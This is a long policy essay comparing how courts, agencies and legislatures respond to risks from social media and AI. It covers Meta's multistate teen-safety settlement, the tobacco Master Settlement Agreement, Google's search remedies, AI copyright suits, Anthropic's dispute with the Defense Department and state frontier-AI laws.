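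### Terms that depend on rivals

Meta argued that when one app restricts teenagers, "they simply move to another". The company has an interest in making this argument, because it loses advertising revenue when teenagers leave, but the argument has some independent support. In November, Spangler (2026) reported in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* that researchers thought the settlement would be effective only if the other platforms also accepted it.

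The two-hour limit applies whatever other companies do. But if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound to "substantively equivalent obligations", Meta must lengthen its night block, tighten its daily limit and pay the states about $5 billion more. The rivals can become bound by settling with the states, by becoming subject to a state or federal law with the same content, or by complying voluntarily in a verifiable way.

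A conditional order addresses the problem of developers A and B, where strict refusals helped only if both adopted them. A judge who had to choose between ordering strict limits on Meta and ordering nothing would face the same problem. Under a conditional order, the stricter rule takes effect only when users have fewer alternatives, so the judge doesn't need to predict whether anyone will sue Meta's rivals or how another court would decide the case.

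The weak point is that rivals have little incentive to join. Meta describes the conditions for its additional payment more narrowly than Bansal and Hendrix do, and mentions only YouTube and TikTok. Each would have to adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and pay about $5.3 billion, a figure that includes the Texas deal. If both did, the states would collect about $15.9 billion more, a third of it from Meta. That gives attorneys general a strong reason to pursue the two companies, but a platform that stays out keeps its $5.3 billion and gains some of the time that teenagers can no longer spend on Instagram. The prospect of losing at trial might persuade it to join.

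TikTok settled with Alabama about a month later. According to Keller's *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026), the terms resemble Meta's and sometimes use the same language. Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok.

Daphne Keller, who studies the regulation of online platforms, found no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. An attorney general is supposed to ask whether TikTok broke the law, but Meta will now pay the state if TikTok gives in. Alabama also has a stake in other states' cases, because it gains if they settle with TikTok, even on poor terms, but not if they win something better at trial. Attorneys general have always collected money from the companies they sue, but a payment from a defendant's rival gives them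 a different incentive.

Other clauses adjust the terms to match other agreements. If another platform settles comparable claims with a state on easier terms, Meta gets equally good treatment in that state. If Meta accepts stricter terms from any one state, all of the states get them within 30 days. The first clause discourages a state from settling leniently with TikTok, because doing so would loosen the rules for Meta too. The second probably makes Meta more reluctant to make concessions, since any stricter terms it accepts from Vermont would also apply in California.

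The parties also planned for new apps. A newcomer can undo the condition about rivals if it works like the existing platforms, has at least 5 million teenage users and holds them for at least 30 minutes a day, for four months in a row. Few court orders define the movement of a risk so precisely, but the definition has gaps. Ten apps with a million teenagers each would never trigger it, and neither would a site like HereHaven. A companion chatbot probably wouldn't either, because it doesn't work like a social network, even though teenagers may well use it in the hours they used to spend on Instagram.

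### Objections, and New Mexico's alternative

Users were not represented in the negotiations. The Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, welcomed the limits, but a 17-year-old who organises a club on Instagram at night has lost something because of them. If a legislature had imposed the same limits, someone could have challenged the statute under the First Amendment, as technology companies and their trade groups regularly do with state social media laws. Meta gave up that argument when it agreed to the terms.

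Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit group, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents are also unlikely to see the audit data, because the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wants "effectiveness obligations", which would require Meta to reduce harm to young people, as measured by outsiders. As it stands, Meta could comply by installing every feature on time, even if teenagers were no better off. Outcome targets would be harder to enforce, because Meta could reasonably argue that school, family and TikTok also affect a teenager's mood.

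Only governments and courts can enforce Meta's settlement with state attorneys general. JURIST notes that it gives private people no new right to sue over violations, though it doesn't affect the existing claims of families and school districts. EPIC points out that many of the duties already appear in state laws, and that the settlement does little about the data practices EPIC blames for the harm. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026), Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replies that nobody gets everything in a settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied.

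New Mexico's case against Meta shows what a state could get by refusing to compromise. In March a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and ordered it to pay $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. In August a judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, an interference with rights that the whole community shares, and compared it to air pollution. The judge ordered another $567 million for a fund to repair the effects. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, called the multistate deal historic but weaker than what New Mexico had won, according to Fortune (2026).

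Torrez has a point about money. The two awards come to about $942 million, or roughly $440 for each of New Mexico's 2.1 million people, while Alabama's share of the Meta settlement is $117 million, or about $23 a person. But Alabama's money is safe from appeal, while a higher court could still cut New Mexico's. Torrez's awards also bind only Meta. The nuisance theory has one advantage for interlinked risks, because the state can seek money to repair a condition affecting the public without proving which teenagers Instagram harmed. But it gives the state no way to address what happens when those teenagers move to another app.

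### What the tobacco settlement did about companies that stayed out

Michigan Public carried a comparison between the social media cases and the tobacco suits of the 1990s. In the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, the four largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop some kinds of advertising, such as billboards and cartoon characters. They raised prices to cover the cost, and small manufacturers that had not signed could then sell cigarettes for less because they had nothing to pay.

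The settlement reduced the signing companies' payments if they lost more than two percentage points of the market to companies that had not signed, and the settlement was a significant cause. Payments fell by 3% for each point lost beyond the first two, so a loss of six points would cut them by 12%. A state could escape the cut by passing and diligently enforcing a law that required non-signing companies to pay into an escrow account for every cigarette they sold in the state. The deposit was close to what the company would have owed if it had signed. The money stayed in the account for 25 years in case the state won a judgment against the company.

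All 46 states passed such a law, because each stood to lose up to a year's payment otherwise, but the remedy worked slowly. Companies outside the settlement grew from less than 1% of the market in 1997 to roughly 8% by 2003. Some sold in only a few states, where a flaw in the law let them reclaim most of their deposits, and legislatures had to amend it. In 2013 arbitrators found that six states had not enforced their laws diligently enough in 2003.

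Meta's negotiators offered states a reward, whereas the tobacco companies used a penalty. The tobacco states lost money if they let outsiders undercut the settlement. The states that settled with Meta keep their $12 billion even if TikTok and YouTube do nothing, and can only gain by acting. The tobacco arrangement also relied on statutes, which bind every seller, including those that enter the market later. The litigation produced the settlement and the pressure to act, but the authority over companies that nobody had sued came from legislatures.

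### Google's search monopoly

A judge chose the remedy in the Google search case after a contested hearing. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search, largely through contracts under which it paid Apple and other companies billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department and a group of states then asked Mehta to order Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement.

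Mehta refused both requests in September 2025. He reasoned that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal contracts, that the evidence tying its illegal conduct to its dominance was too weak to justify breaking up the company, and that a sale would be messy and risky. His reason for rejecting the payment ban fits Fuller's argument. Phone makers and browser developers such as Mozilla depend on Google's payments, and ending those payments could have seriously harmed companies that had broken no law, and their customers.

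The judge in the Google search case chose narrower remedies than the government had sought. Google may not make exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant or its Gemini chatbot app. It must give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how people use search, and let them show its search results for a limited time. The final judgment runs for six years and limits default contracts to one year, so that rivals can bid again.

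Generative AI hardly came up at the 2023 trial over whether Google had broken the law, but many witnesses discussed it at the 2025 hearing on remedies. Judge Mehta saw this as a reason for restraint, because companies such as OpenAI had the money and technology to challenge Google in a way no traditional search company had for decades. He also saw it as a reason to extend the remedies beyond the original violation, so that Google could not use the same kind of contract to secure its position in chatbots. He admitted that the task required looking into a crystal ball, which was "not exactly a judge's forte".

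This seems to me the fairest single description of the difficulty, and Mehta dealt with it sensibly.

 He limited what he had to forecast by keeping the contracts short and leaving much of the detail to a technical committee.

The committee's members need expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI, economics and data privacy, and cannot have worked for Google or its competitors shortly before they serve. They can see Google's source code and algorithms if they keep them confidential. They also help decide which companies qualify for the data and how those companies must protect it. These decisions affect people outside the case, because the order shares data from their searches with companies they did not choose. Unlike Meta's auditor, which checks compliance with a fixed list of duties, the committee helps define Google's duties as the market changes. A similar committee supervised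 Microsoft after its 2002 antitrust judgment. That supervision was first planned to last five years but continued until 2011.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department and a group of states cross-appealed in February, so both the finding against Google and whether the remedy is too mild are open to challenge.

### AI developers

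Google is thus an AI developer under court supervision, and the order covers its chatbot app. But the order protects competition, so a judge enforcing it has no reason to ask whether Gemini is safe. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ordered an AI developer to redesign a model or chatbot for safety under the court's supervision. The Garcia case ended in a private settlement, and Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy pirated files but did not require changes to its models.

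Attorneys general are the most likely to obtain a first order. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 over harm to children, a few months before it went to trial against Meta. Like the Meta case, that suit and the nine state suits against OpenAI rely heavily on consumer protection law. The nine states' claims overlap enough for them to negotiate together. King told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers should take the Meta settlement as a warning that they will not have five to seven years to work out how to treat children.

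Much of the Meta settlement would transfer to a chatbot company. Age checks, parental controls and an auditor with access to internal data make as much sense for ChatGPT as for Instagram, and a state could require stricter limits at OpenAI only if Google, Anthropic and Character.AI have equivalent ones. Such a condition works best when a few companies have most of the users. It works less well for companion chatbots, because small sites like HereHaven also offer them, and fails for open models that people run on their own computers.

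Meta wants app stores to verify users' ages for every app. This would cover small developers that no attorney general has time to sue, but not websites. Tobacco regulators had a similar intermediary in licensed distributors, who handle nearly every pack of cigarettes and already pay tax on them. A state that wanted an escrow law for AI would need to find an equivalent, perhaps the cloud companies that host models or the sites that distribute them.

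## Courts and agencies compared on speed and responsiveness

The states waited almost three years for their settlement with Meta, which then had another six months to change its apps. An agency with the right powers might have acted sooner. But agencies can also take years to write a rule, and no federal agency is responsible for regulating AI models.

Speed alone is a poor basis for comparison, because a quick answer may be wrong or may still come after the injury. Responsiveness here means how soon an institution gives a first binding answer, whether it can act before anyone is hurt, whether it can revise its answer as the technology changes, and whether it can get expert help and companies' confidential data. The table gives rough ratings and groups legislatures with agencies, because an agency cannot act until a legislature gives it power.

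| Measure | Courts | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| First binding answer | Good in emergencies, poor on new legal questions | Good under an existing statute, poor if they need a new one |
| Acting before harm | Poor | Good |
| Revising the answer | Fair, but only when somebody sues | Good on paper, fair in practice |
| Expertise and confidential data | Good on one company, poor on the industry | Good if a statute requires disclosure, otherwise uncertain |

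### Time to a first binding answer

| Episode | Start | End | Time taken | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Suit, May 2020 | First appeals ruling, September 2026 | 76 months | 21 |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | Suit, December 2023 | No ruling on fair use by early November 2026 | Over 34 months | Over 9 |
| States v. Meta | Suit, October 2023 | Settlement, August 2026 | 34 months | 9 |
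| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suit, October 2024 | Ruling that the case could proceed, May 2025 | 7 months | 2 |
| Anthropic v. Defense Department | Suit, 9 March 2026 | Preliminary injunction, 26 March 2026 | 17 days | 0.2 |
| Commerce Department and two Anthropic models | Forced withdrawal, 12 June 2026 | Models restored, 1 July 2026 | 19 days | 0.2 |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 months | 3 |
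| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | In force, January 2027 | 22 months | 6 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | First required audits, 2028 | About 18 months | 5 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | First duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 51 months | 14 |

The last column uses an estimate from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would double ten times in three years, growing about 1,000-fold.

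The column overstates how much models improved during the older cases, because progress used to be slower. METR's figures rise from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on harder tasks in November 2026. That is fewer than five doublings in 20 months, or about one every four months.

How much delay matters depends on the legal question. Better models don't change whether OpenAI needed permission to copy news articles in 2022, though they may change the evidence about the market for news. But they can completely change what counts as a reasonable safeguard against hacking. A refusal policy that was adequate for a model able to do an hour of skilled work may be reckless for one that can do several days' worth.

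In the two quickest episodes, one in a court and one at an agency, an existing law applied and the decision concerned a single organisation's conduct. Most of the slow episodes needed either a new statute or an answer to a question that no court had settled.

### The copyright docket

Copyright suits are the first large test of how quickly courts can settle a basic question about AI. The central question in these suits is whether training a model on copyrighted work is fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) shows 138 suits as of 29 August.

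The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The three companies presented their main arguments for summary judgment in September 2026 (Axios, *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026). At the parties' request, Judge Sidney Stein moved the deadline for replies from 16 October to 6 November, without setting a hearing date (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit*, 2026). On 2 November, publishers who claim rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for an answer (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

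The models in dispute have aged during the litigation. In December 2025, Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, paused the part of the publisher Ziff Davis's suit that concerned nine models, including o3 and GPT-5, that were not already in the joined cases. A ruling on the older models would probably guide later cases, because OpenAI's reasons for copying the articles were much the same for the newer ones. But the fair use test includes harm to the market, and a newer model may cause more harm if it answers more of a reader's questions.

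In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026), Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that court delays affect who wins. In his view, most important legal questions about AI are close enough that a judge could write a plausible opinion either way. While a case is pending, companies invest and customers build on the product, and all of them come to rely on one answer. By the time the judge rules, the other answer would do enormous damage, which few judges want to cause. He concludes that delay has "loaded the dice" in favor of AI developers on the question of training.

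In the first months of 2026, the docket in the Times case grew from 1,082 entries to 1,266, mostly through disputes over evidence. Over about the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. Wilf-Townsend adds that the capital spending four technology companies planned for 2026 would rank 25th among the world's economies, between Sweden and Argentina. A ruling against AI training in early 2024 would have disrupted a much smaller industry.

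The government has since raised the same stakes in court. On 1 September the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) urged Stein to reject any argument that training on copyrighted texts breaks the law. The department argued that rules making it much harder to build an AI industry "threaten national security" and help foreign adversaries, and that if licences were required, only the largest technology companies could compete. These arguments don't strictly decide what fair use means, but a judge will find them hard to ignore.

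Wilf-Townsend's explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because judges may simply find the developers' arguments better. In 2025, two federal judges in California called training highly transformative, meaning that it uses the works in a new way, which weighs heavily in favor of fair use. Wilf-Townsend also hopes that training turns out to be fair use, so the complaint is about how courts reach the answer, not who wins.

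The one appeals ruling so far went against the AI company, but it doesn't necessarily contradict Wilf-Townsend. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material derived from 2,243 summaries, called headnotes, from Thomson Reuters' competing service Westlaw. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was not fair use. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Ross had shut its service in 2021, citing the cost of the suit, so the judges could rule against it without disrupting any customers. Fair use doctrine can also explain the ruling, since Ross wanted to compete directly with the company it copied. The court also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, so the question in the Times suit remains open.

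Ross's closure better supports another of Wilf-Townsend's points, that nobody can tell in advance whom delay will help. A large developer can keep growing during a lawsuit, while a start-up may run out of money. A hospital that doesn't know who will pay for an AI system's mistakes may decide not to use one at all, even if patients would be safer with it.

Delay does more harm when risks are interlinked. In the example of developers A and B, a judge who ordered A to tighten its refusals was relying on a later case against B. If that case took as long as the Meta suit, attackers could use B's model for 34 months. An open model would match B's more than two years before the judgment if it trailed by five months, the lag that the UK's AI Security Institute found for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The order against B would then do little to stop anyone able to run the open model.

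### When a court is quick

A federal court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction 17 days after the company sued over being labelled a supply chain risk. The Defense Department had applied the label in response to Anthropic's opposition to the use of its AI for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In its suit, filed on 9 March 2026, Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for protected speech and denied it a fair procedure (Reddy, Talati and Andrews, 2026, *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding "Supply Chain Risk" Designation*).

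On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin (2026) ordered the government to return to the position of 27 February, before it acted against Anthropic. She delayed the order for seven days and made clear that the department did not have to use the company's products. The order's narrow scope helps explain her speed. She only had to decide whether one defendant had probably broken the law and, if so, order its actions undone. She did not have to decide which safeguards a military AI system needs.

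A plaintiff who wants a developer to make its model safer before trial can seek a preliminary injunction, but this is hard to get. Before hearing the full evidence, the judge would have to order changes to a product that many other people use. The plaintiff must also show that they will probably win and that waiting would do them irreparable harm, which few can do while the basic legal questions remain open.

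The early order did not settle the dispute. In August Lin ruled for Anthropic again, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). But Anthropic had separately challenged a parallel designation in Washington, D.C., and on 25 September a panel of appeals judges there upheld it by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling remained in effect.

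Anthropic then asked the appeals court to reconsider. Based on how the full court has handled similar rulings since 2018, Morse (2026) thinks it will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). More than eight months after it sued, Anthropic had won in one court and lost in another over closely related government decisions.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

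On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading AI models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

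A court could not have acted this way, because a person who only feared an injury would have struggled to establish standing. Officials could also deal with two developers within one summer without waiting for separate cases, which is an advantage when risks are interlinked.

It is much harder to say whether the intervention was right. The models were back 19 days later, which could mean that officials found a danger and fixed it or that they overreacted. Export controls let officials act without first having to persuade anyone outside the government, whereas a court has to give public reasons for an order like this, and the order's opponents can appeal.

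State legislators have acted more openly and less drastically. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to produce similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

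These laws apply to every large developer from the same day, so neither A nor B loses customers by being the only one to comply. But they mostly require disclosure, so a developer could publish a weak framework and follow it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. A state can pass an AI law in a year partly because the law requires less.

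European lawmakers set more demanding rules and took longer to do so. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The draft sorted AI systems by use, with the strictest rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. General-purpose chatbots did not fit easily into that scheme, so lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties for developers of those models began a year later.

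The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Under that schedule, a biased hiring tool could operate without these controls for more than six years after the Act was first proposed. In the United States, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* was already hearing a discrimination claim about hiring software under a statute from 1967.

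### Revising the answer

Judges did not need a new law for the Workday case because general rules were already in force. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of California's highest court, made this a central point in his 2019 lecture *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which described judge-made common law as a backstop that already regulates AI. One of his examples is a 1982 Arizona case about whether a haulage company should pay punitive damages for failing to use information technology to stop its drivers working excessive hours. The court could decide the case even though no statute addressed that technology.

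Cuéllar imagined two futures, one in which AI improved gradually and one in which it transformed work and relationships within a decade or two. He expected the common law to be important in both because it applies general standards such as reasonable behavior. A statute that lists particular models or techniques lacks that flexibility. Congress took a similar view when it codified fair use in 1976. The House committee, in a report quoted by the Department of Justice, declined "to freeze the doctrine in the statute" during a time of rapid technological change and left judges to adapt it to particular cases.

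Dickinson makes the fullest recent argument for relying on case-by-case litigation. Dickinson sees a recurring cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, from the printing press to video games. On this view, lawmakers have to guess how the technology will develop, and they often write the wrong answer into a statute. A judge deciding one dispute at a time makes smaller mistakes, which a later judge can limit. Fuller favoured the same flexible use of precedent.

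Judges can revise only what litigants bring back to them. Alicia Solow-Niederman, a law professor at George Washington University, accepts that courts already regulate AI and sees benefits in it, such as drawing public attention to problems. Her main worry in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024) is that a court may draw a general rule from unrepresentative facts. Many suits also end up in the few districts where technology companies are based, so a small group of judges sees most of the evidence. Plaintiffs with less tangible injuries often drop out early, and later judges cannot refine rules for harms that courts keep turning away. In 2023, for example, a judge dismissed privacy claims against GitHub because the plaintiffs had not identified the private information at stake.

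Some people who share Dickinson's dislike of new regulation also distrust the courts. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues in *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* that lawsuits produce late and fragmentary signals, and that the technology has moved on by the time a precedent emerges. It prefers transparency requirements, industry standards and general laws, with courts enforcing standards instead of inventing them. It also warns that only the largest companies can survive a flood of suits, and Ross is one small company that did not. R Street says little about what would make a developer follow an expensive voluntary standard.

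An agency can revise its rules without waiting for a lawsuit, but it usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer them and defend the final rule in court. Dickinson calls it "ossification" when agencies find this process so burdensome that they stop updating old rules. An agency that took two years to amend a rule on AI safeguards would be about seven doublings behind at METR's current rate. Europe's postponements are a related problem, since lawmakers there spent part of the Act's first years negotiating when it should apply.

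Companies can also sue to stop a rule from applying. Colorado passed a law on discrimination by high-risk AI systems in May 2024 and later moved its start date from February to June 2026. Before anyone had to comply, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. When complying is costly, companies have a strong reason to sue because even a temporary pause saves money. The timing of rules therefore depends on courts as much as the timing of lawsuits does, and a state may soften a law to avoid years of litigation.

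Federal agencies have also become easier to challenge. For 40 years, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. This matters especially for AI because Congress has passed no general AI statute, so an agency that wants to act must apply an older law that wasn't written for AI. Under the previous rule, the agency could revise its reading as models changed and usually expect courts to accept it. Now, once a court has decided what the law means, the agency can't revise that reading because the technology has changed.

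That is a loss of flexibility, but *Loper Bright* does not stop Congress from explicitly giving an agency discretion. A statute could tell officials to set and update testing requirements for frontier AI. Getting Congress to pass such a statute is difficult. Dickinson notes that members introduced more than 150 AI bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024.

### Expertise and confidential data

Courts can order a company to hand over internal records, including private notes more candid than anything most agencies have seen. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and 88 million records of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The output dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop the model repeating protected text.

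The newspapers and authors in the copyright suit could ask only for evidence relevant to copyright. If the records also showed the model helping users hack into computers, nobody in the case would have had a reason to look for it. Protective orders often keep such material confidential, so other plaintiffs and officials may not learn what one plaintiff's experts have seen. The order to produce the records also came more than two years after the suit began.

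Judges are usually not technical specialists, but they can hear from people who are. Rijo reports that OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs supporting its position on fair use, from groups such as librarians, computer scientists and the American Council of the Blind. OpenAI left out briefs that did not help it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Such briefs partly address Fuller's worry about people who are missing from the courtroom, though the groups that file them can't question witnesses or demand documents.

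An agency can employ its own specialists, and under the federal testing framework officials may see several developers' models before release. But the framework is voluntary, and in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell which tests the government runs or whether it treats rival companies alike. State laws on published frameworks and audits give the public more information, although state offices may not have enough specialists to judge what they receive.

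An agency that depends on companies for information may also come to see the industry's problems as its own, which scholars call capture. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules written for them, because they care intensely about the details while the public's interest is weak and scattered. A regulator's staff may also hope to work for those companies later.

Courts are harder to capture than agencies are. A company usually can't choose its judge, and a plaintiff with a good claim can start a case that no official wants to bring. But companies that are often in court can still influence the law by settling the cases they expect to lose and appealing the ones they expect to win, so the precedents that survive may favour them. Google and Character.AI settled the Garcia case before any appeals court could review it.

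Capture by politicians is a separate danger, because an agency that can shut a company out within days can also do so for bad reasons. There was a possible example in 2026. Lin found that the government had acted out of a desire "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising it. The appeals panel in Washington disagreed about the parallel designation, so whether officials misused their power is still in dispute.

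Congress has traditionally guarded against this by creating commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for serious failings, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935. In September 2025 it let President Trump's dismissal of Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter take effect while it considered her case. Wilf-Townsend wrote in May 2026 that the justices appeared ready to limit experiments with independent agencies.

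If its members had no protection from removal, a new AI commission might respond faster, since a president could replace those who moved too slowly. But it would be less likely to resist a president who wanted to punish one developer or spare another. Any developer it singled out would have to go to court for relief, as Anthropic did.

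## How lawsuits, statutes and agencies can work together

The most familiar link between courts and agencies is a lawsuit challenging what officials have done, such as Anthropic's. Each system can also supply what another lacks. Legislators can write a safety rule that juries later apply, decide who may sue over a breach, or shield companies that comply. A judge can pause a case while an agency answers a technical question.

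### Borrowing a standard of care

The patient injured by the hospital attack had to persuade a jury that the developer should have done something differently. This is much easier if the developer broke a safety statute. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law counts as negligence if legislators meant the law to prevent that kind of harm and to protect people like the plaintiff. The effect varies by state. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut, while in Illinois it is strong evidence of negligence, which a jury may still reject.

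A rule that binds every developer can also help victims prove causation. Suppose a statute required both A and B to tighten their refusals, and only B obeyed. B would block its 20 misuses, but 15 of them would move to A's model, raising its total to 55. If A had obeyed too, 40 of those 55 would not have happened, so each victim could show a 73% chance that A's violation made the difference. When neither developer tightened, the figure was 25% and every victim lost. A's argument that the attacker would have gone elsewhere gets weaker as other developers comply, but stronger if attackers can use a good open model or if B also breaks the law.

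The existing state laws are poorly suited to this use. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, so a developer can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. Legislators also wrote the law for catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A judge could well decide that it was not meant to protect one hospital patient.

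Industry custom may help that patient more. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts usually treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American and international lawmakers keep requiring the same few things of frontier developers, including an up-to-date safety framework. A developer without one would therefore look careless even in a state with no AI law.

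Following industry custom doesn't guarantee protection from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the appeals court held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. An AI developer racing its rivals therefore can't defend a rushed release just by showing that they rushed too.

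### Who may sue, and who is protected

Legislators also decide whether a statute gives injured people a private right of action, meaning they can sue under it directly. SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek its penalties, though employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, expressly creates no private right of action. Illinois judges rarely infer one unless the statute would be ineffective without it, which would be hard to argue about SB 315 because it has its own penalties.

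Victims can still sue for negligence, and many courts will let them cite the violation as evidence. But there is a good case for official enforcement when a rule works only if every developer follows it, because an attorney general can pursue developers A and B together, while private plaintiffs sue whoever injured them. However, the attorney general might do nothing.

A safe harbour protects companies from liability if they meet a specified standard. Without one, courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislators may make compliance a complete defence, but they urge caution because the threat of lawsuits encourages companies to do more than the rules require.

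How well a safe harbour works depends on where legislators set the standard. In the earlier example of a developer worth $5 billion, a negligence rule that required the advanced safety regime led the developer to adopt it. If a safe harbour protected any developer with the basic regime, the developer would spend $10 million instead of $50 million, and the total cost to society would rise from $1.05 billion to $2.01 billion. A safe harbour can also go out of date. But it gives every developer the same standard at the same time, which separate verdicts can't do.

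Under the doctrine of primary jurisdiction, a judge can wait for an agency to decide a question within its expertise. The doctrine dates from a 1907 case in which the Abilene Cotton Oil Company sued a railway over its freight rates. The Supreme Court held that shippers had to go to the Interstate Commerce Commission first, because separate juries might find different rates reasonable, making a uniform rate impossible. This was much like Fuller's problem of courts setting prices. Judges can't yet wait for an agency to decide what safeguards frontier AI should have, because no federal agency has the authority to do so. If one did, plaintiffs might have to wait a year or more for its decision.

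### Competing designs

Weil would rely mainly on liability, because developers know their own risks best, and would add regulation where damages fail. The main objection is that a developer pays only for harm that someone can trace to it, and interlinked harms are the hardest to trace.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would rely mainly on regulation and use tort law for situations that no regulation anticipated. They worry that one developer's carelessness can spread, because competitors then have less incentive to be careful. They add that some harms, such as election interference, don't easily translate into injuries that anyone can sue over. The obvious objection is that the United States has no agency to do the regulating, so for now it has tort law without the regulation it is meant to supplement.

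Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Civil rights and consumer protection claims would still be allowed. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, so policymakers could compare approaches instead of relying on one.

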